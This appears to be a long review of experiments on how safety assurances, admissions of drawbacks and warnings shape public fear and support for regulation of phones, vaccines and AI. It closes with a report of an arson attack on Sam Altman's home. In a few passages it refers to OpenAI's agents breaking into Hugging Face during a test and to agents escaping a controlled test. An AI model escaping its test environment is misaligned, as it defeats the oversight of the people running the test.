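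In the first of two experiments, 246 mostly young students and employees of the University of Innsbruck in Austria read a short text about "electrosmog", a popular name for this radiation. Everyone read that the risks were debated and that an international commission considered the current limits adequate. Three-quarters of the versions also described one of three precautions: the commission nevertheless recommended keeping exposure as low as possible, many communities wanted masts kept away from schools and hospitals, or Switzerland had tightened its limits tenfold in some areas. Participants then rated how threatened they felt on a seven-point scale.

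People who had read about any of the precautions felt more threatened on average than those who had not. The differences between the four groups were statistically significant (p = 0.009), but they account for only about 5% of the variation in people's answers (calculated from the published figures). Before reading the texts, the groups had rated other risks, such as smoking and nuclear power, similarly, so they probably did not differ much to begin with.

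Half of the texts also included a sentence saying that some scientists saw substantial uncertainty about whether the current protection was sufficient. The sentence made no significant difference, which surprised Wiedemann and Schütz, who suggested that it may have been too weak. Another possibility is that people learn more from what authorities do than from a remark that scientists disagree, since a tenfold cut in a legal limit suggests that somebody took the danger seriously.

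In the second experiment, with 84 people, some participants read about giving residents a say in where masts go. This did not significantly change how threatened they felt, but they had less trust that the authorities were protecting public health (p = 0.021). Policymakers might have expected public participation to increase trust.

Neither experiment fully tests the airline argument. Every participant read the commission's assurance, even those who read nothing about precautions, so there was no group that heard nothing about safety. Wiedemann and Schütz measured the effect of adding a precaution to an assurance. Their results support the idea that safety measures can sound like evidence of danger, but they can't show whether saying nothing would have been better.

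Wiedemann and Schütz repeated the work with other colleagues and larger groups, mostly of students. In *The Impacts of Precautionary Measures and the Disclosure of Scientific Uncertainty*, Wiedemann, Thalmann and colleagues (2006) studied 639 people at two Swiss universities. They again found that precautions could raise concern and did nothing to improve trust. In *When Precaution Creates Misunderstandings*, Wiedemann, Schuetz and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment with 3,902 students in nine countries.

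Böhmert (2018), in *The Public's Reactions to Precaution*, combined the experiments that compared the same text with and without precautionary advice. He used Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

| Perceived risk of | Effect of precautionary advice (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones | 0.14 | 0.003 to 0.27 |
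| Phone masts | 0.18 | 0.11 to 0.25 |
| Radiation in general | 0.15 | −0.04 to 0.34 |

These effects are small. With a g of 0.18, the average person who read the advice would see more risk than about 57% of those who didn't, where 50% would mean no effect. The result for masts is fairly secure, but the interval for phones only just excludes zero, and the interval for radiation in general includes it.

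In his own experiments, Böhmert found that the advice made people see slightly more risk, but he found no increase in their anxiety. They also reported no more symptoms when he exposed them to a fake Wi-Fi antenna. He concluded that the rise in perceived risk was too small to have further effects. But in an experiment by Cousin and Siegrist, which he reviews, the advice did seem to change behaviour. Of the people who read a booklet with precautions, 54% tended to change how they used their phones over the following two weeks, compared with 35% of those whose booklet left the precautions out. A message can get people to act without frightening them much, which should interest anyone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously.

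Better explanations did not remove the effect. When Böhmert told readers that the advice was meant to help people who were already concerned, nothing changed. When he explained why the measures worked, readers thought that using a phone *without* the precautions was considerably riskier. This is a sensible conclusion, since a measure that greatly reduces exposure implies that there was something to reduce.

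For AI, the nearest equivalent is a company announcing that it has added monitoring or tightened the isolation of its test systems. Some readers will probably take this as a sign that the systems are dangerous. The extra concern about phones was probably misplaced, because the precautions were against a harm that may not exist, but a little more concern about AI agents that have already escaped a controlled test may make people's view of the risk more accurate.

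### Admitting the drawbacks

Companies and governments also have to decide how much bad news to include. Michael Bang Petersen, a political scientist at Aarhus University, and his colleagues studied this during the COVID-19 pandemic, when some researchers were calling for "radical transparency" about new vaccines. Petersen, Bor and colleagues published their results in 2021 in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance*. More than 13,000 people took part, half Danes and half Americans, according to Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, and the researchers had registered their plans in advance.

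Participants read either a vague message about a vaccine or a specific one that disclosed its good or bad features. Disclosing bad features made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance left people no more willing to accept the vaccine, less trusting of the authorities, and more likely to believe conspiracy theories.

A health authority that gave vague reassurance lost trust and gained nothing in return. Being open about drawbacks increased trust but reduced acceptance somewhat, a trade that Petersen argued was worth making. "Openness ensures long-term trust", he said in a statement carried by Medical Xpress' *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* (2021), and he thought that trust would be crucial for revaccination or the next health crisis. However, the experiments measured people's immediate reactions,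 so the long-term benefit is a prediction.

Trust and concern can also rise together when people read safety advice about phones. In a study by Nielsen and colleagues that Böhmert describes, people found information about how to reduce their exposure more trustworthy and useful than either basic facts or technical detail. But compared with people who read only the basic facts, more of those who read this advice came to see phone use as riskier, and they were less willing to have a phone mast near their home. A company that measured only trust would consider the advice a success, even though it could make masts harder to build.

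*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that statements by scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general, and about 61% of that group felt that important information was missing. This fits the case for openness, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment because people often misjudge what changed their minds, and these respondents may have been justifying a view they already held.

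Openness can also go too far. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) changed its public information on vaccines and autism from saying that there was no link to emphasising that a link could not be ruled out. Researchers showed these texts to nearly 3,000 Americans. Those who read the new version thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to have one, and trusted the authority that wrote it less, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026).

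The two studies tested different messages, so this result does not necessarily contradict Petersen's. Petersen's participants learned about drawbacks, whereas the CDC's new text stressed doubt about a question on which scientists broadly agree. The researchers said they were not arguing against openness, and that authorities should describe uncertainty in proportion to the evidence. That is easier for vaccines and autism than for AI catastrophe, where experts disagree about the size of the risk. If an AI company said "we cannot rule out disaster", most readers could not tell whether it was summarizing the evidence honestly or exaggerating.

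### Assurances that prove wrong

Pan Am's other problem was that a disaster followed its campaign. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested a milder version of this in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*. In November 2020, before it was widely known how well the COVID-19 vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine. Half read that it was 60% effective and would significantly reduce infections. The rest read that it was between 50% and 70% effective, that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and that it would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that the best new research put its effectiveness nearer to 40%.

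Before the bad news, the two groups trusted the representative equally and were equally willing to be vaccinated, so admitting uncertainty had not measurably reduced either. Afterwards, trust fell in both groups, but it fell about a third of a standard deviation further among people who had heard the confident version (d = 0.34, 95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.56). Their willingness to be vaccinated also fell further, by a similar amount.

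The cautious representative had also been wrong, since 40% is outside the range of 50% to 70%. This suggests people partly forgave a mistake if the speaker had said one was possible. But the two announcements differed in both tone and figures, so the experiment can't show which difference protected trust. The study was also small and used imaginary announcements, and 71% of the participants were women.

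The British government's handling of BSE, or "mad cow disease", was a real case with much higher stakes. BSE is a fatal brain disease that vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. In 1989 scientists advising the government judged that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if they were wrong. Ministers and officials repeated the comforting part for years. In May 1990, after a cat was found to have a similar disease, the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger in front of television cameras.

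In March 1996 the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people. An official inquiry led by the judge Lord Phillips concluded in October 2000 that the government had not lied, because it had believed the risk was remote. But it had been so anxious to prevent an overreaction that it ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry considered a mistake. When the announcement came, the public felt betrayed and lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

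Nobody can measure how much the reassurance about beef damaged trust, because there is no way to know how Britain would have responded to a more candid message. A fatal disease in the food supply would have damaged trust whatever ministers had said. Still, the inquiry's conclusion is consistent with what Batteux and colleagues found, and it also shows that sincerity is not enough. The scientists expressed their uncertainty in 1989, but other people mostly left it out when they passed on the conclusion. The same could easily happen if a spokesperson shortened an AI developer's safety report, which might be hundreds of pages long, to "we tested it and it's safe".

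### Good news about AI

Experiments on phones and vaccines are only a rough guide to AI, which people know less about and which changes faster. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested reassuring messages about AI's effect on the environment, though not its safety, on a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI can save energy, for example by making buildings more efficient. Others read that training and running AI uses a great deal of electricity, and a control group read neither. The text named either a scientist or a journalist as its source.

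The table shows how far each message moved people's answers compared with the control group. Participants rated AI's environmental effect from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive), and their support for more regulation of AI companies on a scale of the same length. An asterisk marks a result that was statistically significant in the researchers' main analysis.

| Outcome | Good news | Bad news |
|---|---|---|
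| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5* | −29.4* |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 | −10.5* |
| Support for regulating AI companies | −4.2 | +5.4* |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | +15.4* | −6.3* |
| Intention to use AI in future | −0.6 | −9.3* |

The good news clearly made people more optimistic about AI and the environment, and more willing to subsidise the technology it described. It did not significantly change what they thought AI would do to humanity, their own lives or their work. The bad news had broader effects, making people more pessimistic about humanity's future with AI and less inclined to use it.

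If safety messages work in the same way, a company that reassured people about one danger would leave them about as worried as before about AI in general, while bad news about one danger would make them think worse of AI as a whole. But Brodeur and colleagues point out that the good-news text was mainly about energy efficiency in buildings, while the bad-news text was about AI more generally. This difference, rather than any special power of bad news, may explain why the bad news had wider effects. The good news did have one effect beyond its topic, making people more interested in paying for a chatbot.

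The abstract says that positive messages, which gave good news about energy bills, lowered support for regulating AI, but the evidence for this is weak. The drop of 4.2 points was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069), even with a one-sided test, which makes significance easier to reach by looking for an effect in only one direction. When the researchers looked at the two sources separately, the drop was significant only for the version attributed to a journalist. Support started at about 42 on a scale with a midpoint of zero, so even a real drop of this size would have left it well above the midpoint.

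None of these experiments tested a claim that an AI model is safe, and there is little direct evidence on how safety certificates or audits affect the public's fear of AI. A developer can say that its model passed its tests, describe its safeguards, or publish an outside auditor's report, and people may react differently to each. The phone experiments are most relevant to a description of safeguards. An auditor's report is more like the government statistics that the airlines' trade association preferred to quote.

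The speaker may matter more for safety claims than in the study by Brodeur and colleagues, which found almost no difference between scientists and journalists. Unlike those speakers, a developer vouching for its own model has an obvious product to sell, and many Americans already suspect AI companies' motives. An experiment would show how much this suspicion matters if it attributed the same test results to the developer for some readers and to an independent auditor for others. It should also include a group that reads nothing about safety, because testing the airline argument requires that comparison.

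## What do warnings about AI do to the people who read them?

A warning about AI usually makes people more worried about the danger it describes. The experimental evidence for this is fairly consistent, but it is less clear whether worried readers then want stricter rules. Few experiments measured whether readers took any action, the outcome that matters most to many safety advocates.

### What one article can do

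In May 2024, researchers surveyed about 3,000 Americans about AI. Everyone saw a one-sentence definition, and two groups also read a mock news article of about 400 words. One group read that AI would bring better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised teaching. The other read a gloomy article on the same subjects, which described surveillance, unfeeling robots and students who might never learn to write.

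The warning had two to three times the effect of the good news. On seven-point scales, it lowered people's ratings of AI's effect on jobs, health care and other parts of life by 0.80 points, while the good news raised them by 0.40. Support for further AI development fell by 0.67 points after the warning and rose by 0.24 after the good news. The warning also increased support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, and the good news did not reduce that support.

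The warning slightly reduced readers' faith that science can overcome problems (down 0.22 points), a side effect that safety researchers might not welcome. Readers also agreed more strongly that scientists should understand the problems AI might cause before releasing more of it (up 0.31 points).

These estimates are probably somewhat too high. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but people in the control group had no article to skim, so the study partly compared careful readers with everyone else. The published results also give identical figures for support for AI development and for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, which may be a copying error. Because each article made many points, the results don't show which ones changed people's minds.

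A shorter warning had a much smaller effect. In an earlier experiment, some people read a single sentence saying that AI brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of these people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of those who read no message.

### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Some critics say talk of extinction makes people afraid of the wrong thing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* discusses, urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and focus on the risks AI poses today.

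Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether worry about existential risk displaces worry about immediate harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. Some participants read five headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, while others read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or five about benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' headlines would differ in subject but not in style.

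In the first experiment, participants rated how capable AI was of causing catastrophe, present-day harms and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how much it would matter, so they asked about likelihood and impact separately in the second experiment. In the third, they asked about capability, likelihood and impact.

The headlines about existential risk made AI seem more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The results for present harms were less consistent. In the first experiment, the headlines also made AI seem more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points, which is the opposite of what would happen if they distracted readers from those harms. In the second, they lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point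 scale.

That drop is the best evidence for the critics, but there are two good reasons to doubt it. First, Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). Second, the drop did not appear in the third experiment, which found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be chance. The third experiment was the better test because each participant rated all three kinds of outcome, rather than only one as in the second. If the groups were of equal size, the third had about 1,200 ratings per group and the second about 250.

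People in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophe, and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. But they rated the impact of the two as about equally significant. This is hard to take literally if one of the outcomes is the end of humanity, so people may have used the scale to show how seriously they take a subject rather than how much damage they would expect.

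The LessWrong forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* took the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". This goes too far, because the experiments measured only readers' worries. A debate about extinction could take limited newspaper space and legislators' time away from the problem of AI bias, even if readers remained just as concerned about bias. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

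### Which warnings do people say would make them act?

People can believe a warning without being frightened by it, and can be frightened without doing anything. A message is *mobilising* if it gets people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Someone who finds extinction terrifying might not sign a petition because they doubt it could prevent extinction. Someone else might calmly sign a petition about chatbots for children because it seems sensible and takes a minute.

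To find messages that would mobilise people, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wrote three short messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to take action. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages drawn at random from the 18.

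This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, it takes the number of times people chose a message as most compelling, subtracts the number of times they chose it as least compelling, then divides the result by the number of times the message appeared. Each message in this survey would have appeared about 3,500 times, so a message chosen as most compelling 1,400 times and least compelling 700 times would score 700 ÷ 3,500, or 0.2. A score of zero means that people chose the message as most and least compelling equally often.

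Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall, and lowest or second-lowest in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they ranked fourth of the six themes.

People often give high ratings to every message, and forcing them to choose between messages avoids this problem. But their choices only show how the messages rank against each other. Every question produces one winner and one loser, so the scores balance out around zero even if all 18 messages are weak, and the ranking can't show how many people would go to a town meeting after reading one. The study also had no control group to show whether the messages had any effect. Respondents had no real petition to sign, so they were predicting their own behaviour, which people often do badly.

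The researchers' focus groups cast some doubt on the winning theme. Participants cared deeply about jobs, but they rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs could therefore be highly compelling and still lead people to retrain rather than protest. Messages about children may be a safer choice for a campaign, since their scores varied least with wording.

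Trippenbach and colleagues offer several psychological reasons why messages about existential risk did badly. One is that people respond less to dangers they can't connect with their own experience. Another, that people avoid reminders of death, is less convincing because it doesn't fit their results well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about extinction, and focus groups discussing children kept returning to teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots.

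Disbelief and a lack of urgency probably matter too. In a separate survey, researchers asked Americans who disagreed with the 2023 statement on extinction to explain why. The most common reason was that other problems were more important (36%). About 23% said that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% said that it was not a threat yet. Some people gave more than one reason.

Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen message can also noticeably lower a theme's average. The average for mental health would have been about zero without a message about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore". Existential risk did badly across so many groups that wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but three messages are a small sample of what advocates could say about it.

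The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and they wanted to find ways to mobilise the public. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* says the paper concludes that a campaign on everyday concerns "creates the conditions for successful regulatory change". The survey did not follow any campaign, so it provides no evidence of this effect.

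The paper includes one piece of evidence about what people do rather than what they say they would do. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the best-known warnings about extinction and rose in late August 2025, when the press was reporting on suicides linked to AI. This fits the idea that concrete harms get more attention. But searching takes little effort, and some people may have been looking for news about the suicides.

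### Explaining AI instead of raising the alarm

The FrameWorks Institute is an American think tank that advises charities on how to talk about social problems. Its *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends starting with how AI works and redirecting attention "away from fear and hype". This advice draws on tests described in the methods supplement to the institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026).

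Researchers at the institute ran three online surveys between July 2022 and March 2023, with 7,867 American adults in total. Each participant read one of 32 short texts or, in the control group, nothing. The texts were mostly about how AI can reproduce society's biases, who is responsible for fixing this, and how much AI depends on people.

The charts published to support the recommendations show changes of 2% to 7% compared with the control group. Agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among people who read a text saying that AI "echoes" the interests of powerful people, and 1.75% higher among those who read a similar text about society's biases that left out the point about power. Agreement that AI doesn't need humans was about 4% and 6% lower among readers of two texts about the people who design, check and use AI.

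Each text had only about 225 readers, so the surveys could reliably detect only differences of about a quarter of a standard deviation or more. With 32 texts, chance alone would produce one or two significant results per outcome on average. The institute also tested some ideas in interviews and group discussions, which gives a little more reason to trust the ones it kept.

The surveys asked about support for regulation and about voting for candidates who favour it, but all the charts are about what people understand. So the charts can't show that people who understood bias better also wanted more done about it.

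The tests also don't support avoiding fear. None of the 32 texts warned about extinction or loss of control, so the researchers never compared an explanation with a frightening message. Some of the explanations are also dated. In their surveys, the researchers counted it as a misconception that AI can do everything it needs without humans. That was an uncontroversial example in 2022, and the belief is still false if taken literally. But after the Hugging Face break-in, an explanation that leaves readers thinking AI does nothing on its own would reassure them too much.

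### An audience at Harvard

Participants in all these experiments spent at most a few minutes on each text. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people at Harvard heard the case for extinction risk at much greater length. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions.

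Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The rise in the median from 50% to 70% makes the change look bigger than it was. Respondents had to choose one of seven ranges, and the reported medians are the midpoints of the ranges that the middle respondent chose. That choice moved up by one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times. Of the 35 who changed their answer, 29 went up and 6 went down.

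Chance is a poor explanation for such a lopsided split. Kestin and Soares calculate that their results are 3,734 times as likely under the best-fitting hypothesis as they would be if people moved up or down at random. This figure overstates the evidence, because they chose the best-fitting hypothesis after seeing the data. A Bayes factor that treats every possible split as equally plausible beforehand is about 590, which is still very strong evidence that people mostly moved up.

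The study doesn't show why people's answers changed. A control group, such as people who took the same survey before and after a different talk, would have helped. News is unlikely to have changed many minds during a one-hour event, but people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer he argued for. Anonymous polling reduces the pressure to agree with him but doesn't remove it. The study would also be more convincing if the speaker hadn't co-written it.

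The audience had also chosen to attend, probably knowing from the book's title what they would hear. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. It is hard to say how the general public would have reacted. People less inclined to agree might have changed their views less, but in this audience, newcomers to the subject changed theirs most. Of the 15 who said they had previously heard only a little about these arguments, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

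### AI experts who barely moved

A larger group of experts was also hard to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with professional or graduate-level experience in AI, about 10% of those emailed. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after a short reading. The reading was an argument by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an essay on technological risk by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or an ordinary *Wired* article that did not mention existential risk.

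Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Field suggests that experts see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and that reading a few pages won't change their view. That may be right, but the study was too small to show it. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text, so the study could have missed even a fairly large difference between two texts.

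Field also found that the experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned about catastrophe. For example, 41% of those less familiar with "scalable oversight", the problem of supervising systems more capable than people, agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 15% of those who knew the concept well. He concludes that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, and that communication should start with basic concepts. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read safety research, so their concern may explain their familiarity.

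### Who gives the warning, and how long it lasts

Advocates often wonder whether a warning would work better if someone else gave it. The experts in Field's study found the extract by Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, the most convincing of the four readings. But the readings also differed in their arguments, so this result can't separate the effect of who wrote them from the effect of what they argued. The experiment on AI's environmental effects did separate the two, and the source hardly mattered, but the sources it named were a scientist and a journalist, neither of whom had a product to sell.

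When a chief executive warns about the company's own product, some listeners will believe the warning more because it seems to go against the company's interest, while others will believe it less because they take it as advertising. An average across all listeners could hide both reactions.

Unlike readers of the written warnings, the audience at the Harvard talk could also question the speaker and hear someone else challenge him. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research, going back to studies of elections in the 1940s, which found that people are influenced mainly by opinion leaders they know. If the same applies to AI, a survey in which people read a text alone on a screen may underestimate how much a warning influences them once they start discussing it.

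How long the effects last is also unknown. None of the studies described here followed up with its participants weeks later, and Field lists this among the limitations of his own. In Pew's national polls, concern about AI stayed flat after August 2023. It should have kept climbing if every alarming article permanently lowered its readers' opinion of AI by as much as the mock article did. The effects may wear off, good news may cancel them out, or most of the people open to persuasion may already have changed their minds.

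The researchers who tested the mock articles thought their effects were large because the public had not yet formed strong opinions about AI. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass Report*, based on focus groups and a survey of 2,774 British adults, describes a public that "has already made up its mind". If opinion has hardened, the same article would probably have less effect today, although the comparison is imperfect because one survey was British and the other American.

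All of these studies also took place before the summer of 2026. When Trippenbach and colleagues tested their messages, advocates who warned about loss of control had to ask people to imagine it. They can now describe what happened at Hugging Face. If the messages about existential risk did badly because they were abstract, messages that start from a real incident might do better. Repeating the survey with a few such messages would be cheap.

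### Fear, support for regulation and action

| Study | Warning | Participants | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mock news articles (2024) | About 400 words on AI's harms | About 3,000 Americans | People who read only a definition | Support for AI development down 0.67 points and for regulation up 0.21, on seven-point scales |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines on existential risk | 10,800 Americans and Britons | People who saw no headlines | AI seemed more capable of catastrophe, by 0.25 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale; no consistent change for present harms |
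| Trippenbach and colleagues | 18 short messages | 1,063 Americans | The other messages | Jobs and children ranked high, existential risk lowest |
| FrameWorks Institute | 32 short texts, mostly on bias | 7,867 Americans | People who read nothing | Charted beliefs about bias and human involvement changed by 2% to 7% |
| Kestin and Soares | One-hour event on extinction | 89 people at Harvard | Their own earlier answers | Average estimate up 6 percentage points |
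| Field | Short readings | 111 AI experts, 87 after the reading | Their own earlier answers and a neutral article | No significant change |

The first two studies are the most reliable evidence of how warnings affect ordinary readers, because they had large samples and control groups. In both, a few minutes of reading changed people's beliefs about what AI might do. The articles about danger that Hou and colleagues tested in 2026 also gave readers a worse view of AI's effect on society. However, most of these studies measured perceived risk rather than worry.

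In the experiment with mock articles, support for regulation changed much less than opinions of AI did. This may be partly because most Americans already wanted AI regulated, which left fewer people to persuade.

A bigger problem for advocates may be that people give AI low priority. In June 2025, the Seismic Foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment, according to Trippenbach and colleagues. A voter can want AI regulated and still choose a candidate for other reasons. So a warning would be useful if it made AI matter more to how people vote, even if it didn't change their opinion about regulation. Neither the experiment with headlines nor the one with mock articles reported an effect on how much priority people give AI.

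The evidence on whether warnings lead people to act is the weakest. Hoes and Gilardi measured whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article gives no results for it. Trippenbach and colleagues asked people which messages would make them act, and the answers are a reasonable guide to which messages a campaign should try first. But a campaign can't use them to predict how many signatures it will get, or whether the lowest-ranked message might still win over a few people who would work on the problem for years.

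## Should people who work on AI safety change their message?

People who work on AI safety have long argued among themselves, mostly in essays and comments on internet forums, about how to talk to the public. Unlike the executives who complain about fear, hardly any of them want the public to be calmer. Most think that voters and politicians worry too little about the worst outcomes, or do too little about them. If their advice worked, people would probably become more worried about AI.

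*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which leaders in the field ranked advocacy, policy and governance as their top priorities. They disagree about what advocates should say. Some want to make the warning respectable. Others would start with harms people can already see, recruit different spokespeople, or tell the public exactly what they fear, including extinction.

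### Making the warning respectable

The 2022 essay *Reframing the AI Risk* observes that taking the danger seriously was bad for a researcher's career. The media had made superhuman AI sound like science fiction, and researchers remembered earlier decades when the field had promised too much. Many who privately believed in the danger therefore kept quiet. The essay calls for a frame that would let them speak up together. It should be *robust* (true, and able to survive scrutiny), *respectable* (people gain standing by supporting it) and *safety-promoting* (it leads companies to reduce the risk).

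The essay suggests talking about AI as software. Most people would agree that it is mad to put a program in charge of critical infrastructure if nobody has audited its code or can fix its bugs. A speaker can then argue for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models, without mentioning superintelligence. An official who would be embarrassed to talk about rogue machines can repeat this argument in any meeting.

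The essay describes a classic experiment about 600 people with a deadly disease to show how much framing matters. When researchers said that a treatment "saves 200 lives", 72% of participants chose it over a gamble. When they said that "400 people will die", 22% did. Those two descriptions are equivalent, because if 200 of the 600 live, the other 400 die. But a speaker who replaces "AI may pursue goals that nobody gave it" with "AI is buggy software" changes the claim and leaves out the part that worries them most.

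Readers of the essay made a similar point. One objected that "bugs" implies developers know what they want and only need to program more carefully, when in fact the model's behaviour comes from a training process they don't fully understand. Another imagined a researcher who asks what "advanced software security" means, works it out, and concludes that the paranoid people have started using euphemisms, in which case the speaker would lose more trust than by speaking plainly.

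The essay acknowledges that its frame suits products on the market better than experiments inside laboratories. For experiments, it suggests borrowing words from nuclear power and pollution, such as saying that a "glitch" could "spill over" into the outside world. The frame's poor fit with experiments matters more now because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which "glitch" does not describe well.

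Talk of human-level AI also carries less stigma than it did. One reader predicted in 2022 that it would seem less outlandish as models improved, so disguising the subject would bring less benefit. Four years later, the American government has put "Super Intelligence" in the name of its testing centre.

### Starting with harms close to home

Other advocates think AI safety researchers open with their least persuasive point, extinction, which most people can't see or do much about. These advocates would begin with chatbots that form relationships with children, biased hiring software or the local data centre. They hope public anger about such things will lead to laws on testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, which governments could later use against larger dangers.

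They cite Britain's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The Act followed the death of a teenager, Molly Russell, to which a coroner found that harmful online content had contributed. It covered much more than the content she had seen, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots.

A randomised trial gives this position some support. In March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, had 3,467 adults read about different harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. The low score for extinction matches the American message test by Trippenbach and colleagues, but the middling score for jobs does not. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a stated intention, though the total doesn't show which harm persuaded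 them.

Advocates also point out that about 300 people came to the largest protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on the risk of extinction, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison is unfair because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a march. The petition also asked for something the town could decide. People may be moved partly by the chance of winning, which an extinction campaign could also offer if it asked for something smaller and more local.

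The weak point of this position is the claim that regulating small harms will lead to regulating large ones. An inspector who checks whether a chatbot encourages self-harm needs different skills and powers from one who checks whether a model can escape from a test. The Online Safety Act did expand, but to cover related harms. Supporters admit that nobody has yet shown that a law about children and chatbots would turn into one that restrains the most advanced models.

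### The attacks in San Francisco

At about four in the morning on 10 April 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Security staff put the fire out. Less than an hour later, according to the authorities, he threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters, where police arrested him. SFist's *20-Year-Old Texas Man Accused of Firebombing Sam Altman's House Enters Not Guilty* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt.

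Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, of throwing a Molotov cocktail at the home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. He pleaded not guilty in May to attempted murder and attempted arson, and he also faces federal charges, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, so the evidence had not yet been tested at trial.

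*Man charged after allegedly throwing Molotov cocktail* (Barr, 2026) reports that gunfire also struck Altman's home within days of the first attack. Police arrested two people and released them while the investigation continued. The two reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama, and their motive is not public.

Police found a document Moreno-Gama had written, called "Your Last Warning", which allegedly called for the killing of AI executives and investors and listed names and addresses, according to Local News Matters (2026). Court filings quote him on humanity's "impending extinction". Federal prosecutors allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill the head of an AI company (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

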